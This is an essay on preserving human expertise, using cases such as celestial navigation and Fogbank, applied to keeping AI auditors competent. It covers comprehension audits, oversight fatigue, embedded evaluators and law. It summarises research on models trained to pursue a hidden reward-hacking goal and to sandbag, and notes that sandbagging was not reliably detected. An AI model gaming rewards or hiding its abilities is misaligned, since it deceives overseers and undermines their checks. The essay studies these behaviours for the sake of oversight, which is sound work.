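The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. To navigate by the stars, an officer measures the angle between a star and the horizon, notes the exact time, and uses printed tables to find a line that the ship must be on. The ship's position is where two or more of these lines cross, usually to within a mile or two. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system.

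The Navy devotes few resources to preserving celestial navigation, and its officers get little practice. The Naval Academy began with about three hours of teaching, which is enough to show midshipmen how the method works but probably not enough for them to use a sextant on a rolling deck years later, because people quickly lose accuracy in physical skills they don't use. Officers who become ships' navigators get further training. There is no good public evidence of how well crews would navigate in a war without satellites.

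Restoring the course was easy because the knowledge had never disappeared. Government offices still published the tables every year, and international rules still required merchant officers to learn the method. Most of this knowledge can also be written down in a textbook, unlike a weapon designer's judgement.

In the early 2010s Mitsuru Kawai, a veteran Toyota manager, set up manual lines in the company's highly automated Japanese factories. At one forge, workers hammered and turned hot metal into crankshafts, a job that machines normally did. Kawai wanted people to know the process well enough to improve the machines, which can only repeat what people have programmed them to do.

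Workers on these lines practiced as part of their daily job, and Toyota recovered some of the cost by using what they made. In 2014 the company credited the experience with cutting material waste in crankshaft production by about 10% and making the production line much shorter. Those are Toyota's own figures, and an ordinary efficiency drive might have achieved some of the same savings. They are still a better measure than course attendance, because waste falls only if someone has found the cause.

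### What kept the skills alive?

| Skill | What people practise | How often | Who pays | Main evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | Inspection, simulation, refurbishment, some prototypes | All year, though few have taken a new design to production | US taxpayers | The laboratories' own yearly judgements |
| Submarine design | Designing and building submarines | Only when there are orders | British taxpayers | Cost and lateness of the next class |
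| Reactor operation | Simulated accidents, plus normal shifts | Every few weeks, with a test each year | Plant owners | Test results under NRC inspection |
| Celestial navigation | Star sights and calculations | A few hours, then more for navigators | US Navy | Little that is public |
| Forging | Making parts by hand | Daily, for the workers chosen | Toyota | Less waste, by the company's account |

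Real work has the best record of preserving expertise, chiefly because it exposes mistakes that nobody would think to put in an exercise. But the work has to be close to the skill being preserved. Barrow's designers did plenty of work on surface ships, which did little to maintain their knowledge of submarines. Similarly, refurbishing warheads mainly preserves the skill of refurbishing them.

Exercises are the only choice when the real event is too rare or dangerous, and they work best when someone outside the organisation checks the results. Of the five cases, only reactor operation has a regulator that routinely inspects how the skill is tested. Weapon designers get plenty of review, but from colleagues who learned from the same tests and programs.

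Records were least useful on their own. The Soviet team had an excellent description and still had to repeat most of the experiments. NNSA had a written warning about overconfidence and did not act on it, and RAND found that some lessons from past submarine programmes had been forgotten or ignored. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes preserving, protecting and teaching weapons knowledge as parts of one job. That approach is more promising than an archive that nobody has to use.

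Money helped recover expertise when people who still had it were available to hire. The ministry could hire Electric Boat's designers, but NNSA could not hire anyone who knew about the impurity. Its engineers had to discover it themselves, and they did not do so by the deadline, even though the work had been made a national priority.

The Fogbank programme lacked continuous production and enough time for trial runs. The Astute programme lacked designers who had recently worked on another submarine, and its customer was unable to see that the work was going wrong. The US Air Force had a similar weakness in oversight when NNSA refurbished the B61 bomb. GAO found that the officer responsible for oversight lacked technical and managerial expertise, and that the Air Force did not object to missing tests until production was about to start. An organisation can therefore keep its builders busy and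 still lose the people who are supposed to check their work.

### When letting go made sense

Preserving a skill can cost more than rebuilding it. Production of the W76 ended in 1987, 20 years before the Fogbank crisis. The $69 million overrun averages about $3.5 million a year over that period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* puts the cost of the new factory at $50 million, which brings the average to about $6 million a year. If keeping the old factory staffed and running would have cost more than that, NNSA saved money by letting the skill lapse. The overrun was only about 2% of what the agency then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

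Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* similarly concludes that NNSA recovered Fogbank once it gave the work some emphasis, although people had used the loss of the material to argue for newly designed warheads. This makes the recovery sound easier than it was, since the first major effort failed, but it is right that the loss was not permanent.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the United States no longer needs such complex weapons. With simpler ones, it could do without Fogbank and the skill of making it. Before trying to preserve a skill, an institution should ask whether a simpler design would remove the need for it.

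RAND criticizes the ministry for failing to foresee the effects of the submarine gap and for leaving the cost of rebuilding out of its budget. It does not say that Britain should have avoided the gap at any price. Even with a realistic estimate, the government might still have chosen to stop building for a decade and pay later. The Naval Academy made a similar choice when it stopped teaching celestial navigation, which saved teaching hours and apparently did no harm.

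In all these cases, the institution discovered it lacked the skill before the loss did irreparable damage. Fogbank's makers knew they had failed because the material did not pass its tests, and they could take another year to fix it because the old warheads were still in service. The operators at Three Mile Island had a couple of hours to respond, and they did not know what was wrong for most of that time.

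## What could keep human auditors of AI competent?

Nuclear plants regularly test their operators on failures that have not happened yet, so the first sign of lost skill is usually a bad mark in a simulator. The people responsible for AI systems face no such test. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme under which an AI company must stop work if its staff cannot show that they understand its AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues, among others, have proposed ways to keep people competent. Since September 2026, AI companies have begun to try one of these by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

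### Examining the people who directed the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which outside auditors test whether an AI company's staff understand work they directed. If the staff do not understand it, the company would pause releases. The auditors would spend months inside the company, first training like new technical staff, then following its code changes, experiments and planned releases to decide what to examine.

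Each audit covers one "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe, an added dataset or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the agents and accepted their results has to answer for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important or because of a warning sign, such as a fall in comments from human code reviewers.

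The auditors prepare in secret, then give the team enough notice to arrange a meeting but not enough to cram. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and they follow up on weak answers.

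| Depth of understanding required | What staff have to explain |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the field understands them |

For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer, but nobody has to know everything. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass is for gaps in less important areas and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team shows the auditors that it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything, and the company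 would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal.

If the expert on an important system leaves, the scheme also gives the people who keep building on that system about two months to learn it well enough to pass.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built a tool that ranks experimental models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the design well and says that the tool excludes any run that stops early. When the auditors ask to see where it does this, the team finds that the tool instead fills in missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could be ranked best. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

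In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, reruns the test, and reports only the second result. The engineer cannot say what caused the first result or justify leaving it out. The auditors recommend more rigour but still pass the team, because its members can explain what they did and what they still don't know. A company could therefore pass every comprehension audit and still do poor science, so it would need other audits as well.

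The auditors have to be experts. They may use AI to prepare, but they must run the meeting and decide the grade from their own understanding. The audits would therefore keep them in practice, though more at judging explanations than at finding faults themselves.

### How many audits are enough?

If a quarter of all contributions would fail, a single random audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. Two have a 56% chance, and so on:

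chance that every audit is a pass = (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

The detection probability, the chance of finding at least one failure, is one minus this. Solving for the number of audits gives:

number of audits = ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate), rounded up

For 99% detection at a failure rate of 25%, this is 4.605 ÷ 0.288, or just over 16, so auditors need 17 audits. The table gives results for other rates, which match Bodkin and colleagues' published figures.

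| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Random audits work well for detecting a widespread loss of understanding, but finding a rare one takes many audits, so auditors would have to rely more on warning signs to catch rare failures.

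The calculation assumes that auditors choose contributions at random and that the audits' results are independent. In practice, failures may cluster in one overworked team. If auditors took all 17 contributions from two or three teams, they would learn much less than if they spread the audits across the company.

It also assumes that the examination catches every team that does not understand its work. If it caught only 70% of such teams, auditors would need 24 audits instead of 17. Even after 17 passes in a row, auditors could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 16%.

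### What a pause would cost

No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months, without binding pauses. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours from two full-time auditors and about 150 from the company's staff, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. At that pace, 90 audits in three months would take about eight auditors and 540 hours of staff time in meetings, a small expense for a leading AI company.

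The pause itself is the larger cost, because a company that holds back a model when its staff cannot explain part of it may lose customers to a rival that does not check. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and think the strongest remedy would be a law requiring every company to do them. Until such a law exists, a company has an incentive to define "important" narrowly, so that few gaps count as failures.

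The pilot's results might also be hard to interpret. If nearly every team passed, either the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues say the results could not show which. A version of Collins's imitation game might help. The company could give some people who had never worked on a contribution a day to prepare with AI, send them to answer questions about it, and see whether the auditors noticed.

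Another objection is that the audits would produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person blamed for an automated system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues would ban disciplinary action over failed audits and keep the results out of performance reviews. That would help, but coworkers would still know whose answers had delayed a release. If one engineer has to direct 50 agents, a failed audit is also better evidence about the workload than about the engineer.

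### How much understanding is enough?

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum standard for anyone who oversees AI, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. Below that level, the person can still approve the system's work but cannot really judge it.

The threshold consists of three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Verification means finding unsupported steps and contradictions in an answer that sounds right. Reconstruction means reworking the reasoning under time pressure without the AI's summary. Boundary awareness means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and stopping the work or passing it to someone else.

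Auditing an AI's work demands less than full contributory expertise. A programmer does not need to remember a language's exact commands, but must be able to work out what a program assumes and how it could fail. Auditing probably demands more than interactional expertise, because someone who can discuss a program well may not be able to find a bug in it. Lin and colleagues would test for this skill by putting a bug into a program and asking the overseer to diagnose it without AI. For a similar test in medicine, doctors could review patient records that contain deliberate errors.

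Lin and colleagues give the organisation three options if people can't meet the threshold. It can redesign the system so that people stay more involved, narrow the job or add a second reviewer, or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it. It should not leave a person accountable for work they can't check. This addresses the scapegoating problem better than a promise not to punish anyone, because it changes who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

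Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly when understanding falls below a threshold, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse and no pass mark. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots and found that nearly all could still notice a faulty instrument, even when they could not diagnose the problem, so the pilots had not lost all their skills at once. If auditors' understanding also declines gradually, any pass mark is partly a decision about how much risk to accept, which someone has to make for each job.

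### When overseeing wears down the overseer

An auditor who is competent today may not be competent next year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents repeatedly request permission from their users, often with more detail than anyone can read. Users tire and start approving plans because they are well written, or accepting code because it has passed its tests. They then get less practice at the critical reading the job requires.

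People's approvals may also change the agents, since developers often use such approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired people approve confident, simple summaries more readily, training could produce more such summaries, which would make careless approval even easier. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

They want developers to add some deliberate friction. A system could ask users to write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or require an explicit check before an action with serious consequences. It could also batch related actions, so a person makes one careful decision instead of 30 quick ones, and leave simple checks to software.

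Organisations that use agents could give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They should stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and nobody should review work if they benefit from its approval. Organisations could also watch for reviews that take less and less time while the approval rate stays the same. But this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can evade it by leaving the page open for longer.

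Some critics expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise its actions. This difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people won't adapt. Nobody has tested the remedies together, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. An organisation would probably have to require such systems, since users may switch them off if given the choice.

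The argument applies to auditors as well as users. In Anthropic's search for security incidents, for example, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. An auditor who spends years confirming an AI's selections may get good at confirming them but lose the ability to find what the AI left out.

### Planted faults and auditing games

One remedy Mitchell and colleagues list is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, which also measures the reviewer's skill directly. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Planted errors also give reviewers more faults to find, which matters most when real ones are rare.

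Measuring how often a reviewer catches errors takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, their true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. To get enough data, organisations would have to combine results over several months or across a team. They would also have to remove every planted error before it reached a customer.

Auditing games are a larger version of the same exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, to get higher scores. For example, the model had learned from invented documents that the reward model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. The three teams that could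 examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Four teams are too few to show much about how skilled auditors are in general, but the result suggests that access matters. The teams may also have benefited from knowing there was something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop looking at a model that may have nothing wrong with it.

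A later game, described in UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), came closer to that problem. One team trained some models to hide their abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Another team tried to work out which models were sandbagging and which were simply weak, but could not do so reliably. Training the models further on the task brought out hidden abilities well, but it could also improve a model that wasn't sandbagging, which would make it look as if it had been.

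As practice, these games have an advantage over most real audits because the players find out whether they were right. Telephone engineers planted thousands of faults to compile a dictionary but didn't use them to train technicians. An AI company could use the same flawed models to compile a dictionary and to train auditors. The auditors would still be practicing on flaws that someone had thought of, so the company should change the games' designers often and keep their methods secret. Neither study tested whether playing made anyone better at later audits. A company could find out by giving half of its new auditors a year of games and then testing all of them on a flaw that none had seen.

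Some people would rather spend the money on AI auditors, which can play the same games at any hour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent found the hidden goal from the chocolate game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when it combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Models have improved a lot since then. AI is already clearly the better choice for searching large numbers of records.

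But the two kinds of spending are not really alternatives. An AI auditor may share blind spots with the model it audits, as activation oracles did when they missed their own fixations, so somebody has to check for that. Having human teams play the same games as the agents would show which flaws only people find. If people found nothing that the agents missed, even when outsiders designed new kinds of flaw, a company would have good grounds to train fewer human auditors.

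### Keeping some work for people

Games cannot teach everything, and real work has been the best way to preserve skill in weapon laboratories and shipyards. An AI company could reserve some of its diagnostic work for people without slowing repairs much. When an agent fixes a crash, a trainee could get the original logs and a copy of the broken system, find the cause independently, and compare the answer with the agent's. ByteDance's repair software removes whole groups of machines without identifying the faulty one. Those machines would make good practice material, and the trainees' work would also help identify the faults.

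The more AI speeds people up, the more output a company loses when they work without it. Suppose a company's engineers spend half a day every two weeks, or 5% of their time, working without AI. If AI makes them four times as productive, as the median researcher in Anthropic's survey estimated, the company loses a little under 4% of its output. Reactor crews often spend one week in six on training, more than three times as much time. But a nuclear plant cannot easily drop that training when it is busy, because its operators would lose their licences, whereas an AI company could cancel the unaided half-day before any important release.

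Newcomers also need someone to learn from. An apprentice auditor would sit in on examinations, propose questions and grade the answers before seeing the senior auditor's grades. Over a few dozen audits, the two could see where they disagreed and why. Researchers who took part in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance until they had discussed their scores, so discussing the grades might be the most useful part of the training.

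Finding enough teachers is hard. The people who could teach are senior staff who traced faults themselves before AI agents took over that work, and they are now at their most useful to both AI companies and the auditors who might hire them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with long-term access similar to an employee's, could learn from the people who still have this experience. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model arrive too late. Some recent incidents began much earlier in development, and a model may do the most damage while the company uses it internally.

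In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, including expertise in how tests of leading models can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company.

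OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise.

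Two of the assessors have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, or those of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

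| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | No company veto, some redactions | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work | Control of its own report, but with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

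OpenAI also approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These protections are sensible for a short project, but six weeks is too short to learn how a company's systems usually behave. Learning whom to believe takes even longer, and Collins needed years among physicists to do it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

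Evaluators should learn much more from longer placements. Before the new arrangement, METR had one person spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and that person found several new weaknesses. The work helped Anthropic and was also good practice for the evaluator, because the systems were real and nobody knew the answers in advance. An evaluator who did this for several years, at more than one company, would gain experience that few people have.

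Money may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, the combined sum could pay for about 800 evaluators for five years, though much of it will probably go on computing and software. Anthropic also says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. People are unlikely to plan a career around posts that last a few months and depend on a company's goodwill.

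Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison, because a bank cannot send its supervisors away. The difference affects training as well as independence. Bank supervisors work for a permanent public body that can hire juniors, move them between banks and keep their knowledge when they leave. METR and the other assessors are small, and AI companies can offer the assessors' best people similar work at higher pay. OpenAI's rules include "cool off" periods to limit conflicts of interest, but if such rules make it harder to move between companies and assessors, they will also shrink an already small pool of recruits.

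### What the law requires of overseers

Lawmakers could make these posts permanent and set a skill standard for them. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this so far. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, resist trusting its output too much, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

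Neither article requires an examination. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is unclear about how much an overseer must understand, and Gaube and colleagues treat who is qualified as an open question. An employer could probably satisfy the rule with a training course and a certificate of attendance. The articles also cover particular uses of AI, not the research that produces the leading models, so they would not require an OpenAI engineer to understand an agent's code.

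These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The delay gives employers more time to train overseers but also less reason to start soon.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes a US discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As government staff, the evaluators would not need a company's permission to stay, which would answer part of Gyges's objection. But access and authority would not make them competent, and the government would be competing with companies and nonprofit assessors for the same few experts. Most of the draft's measures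 would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be enough time to train some evaluators if the government began at once.

Voluntary standards have a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that auditors for the standard check whether a company has the right management processes, but not whether its staff understand their work.

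A government could model a stricter rule on the licensing of reactor operators, requiring AI auditors to pass a practical test before they start and again every year or two. Auditing games could supply the test. Each candidate would get several models, some with a planted flaw, and would have to say which were flawed and explain why. Even UK AISI's specialists could not reliably identify the models that were hiding their abilities, so examiners would have to set the pass mark carefully to avoid ending up with no licensed auditors.
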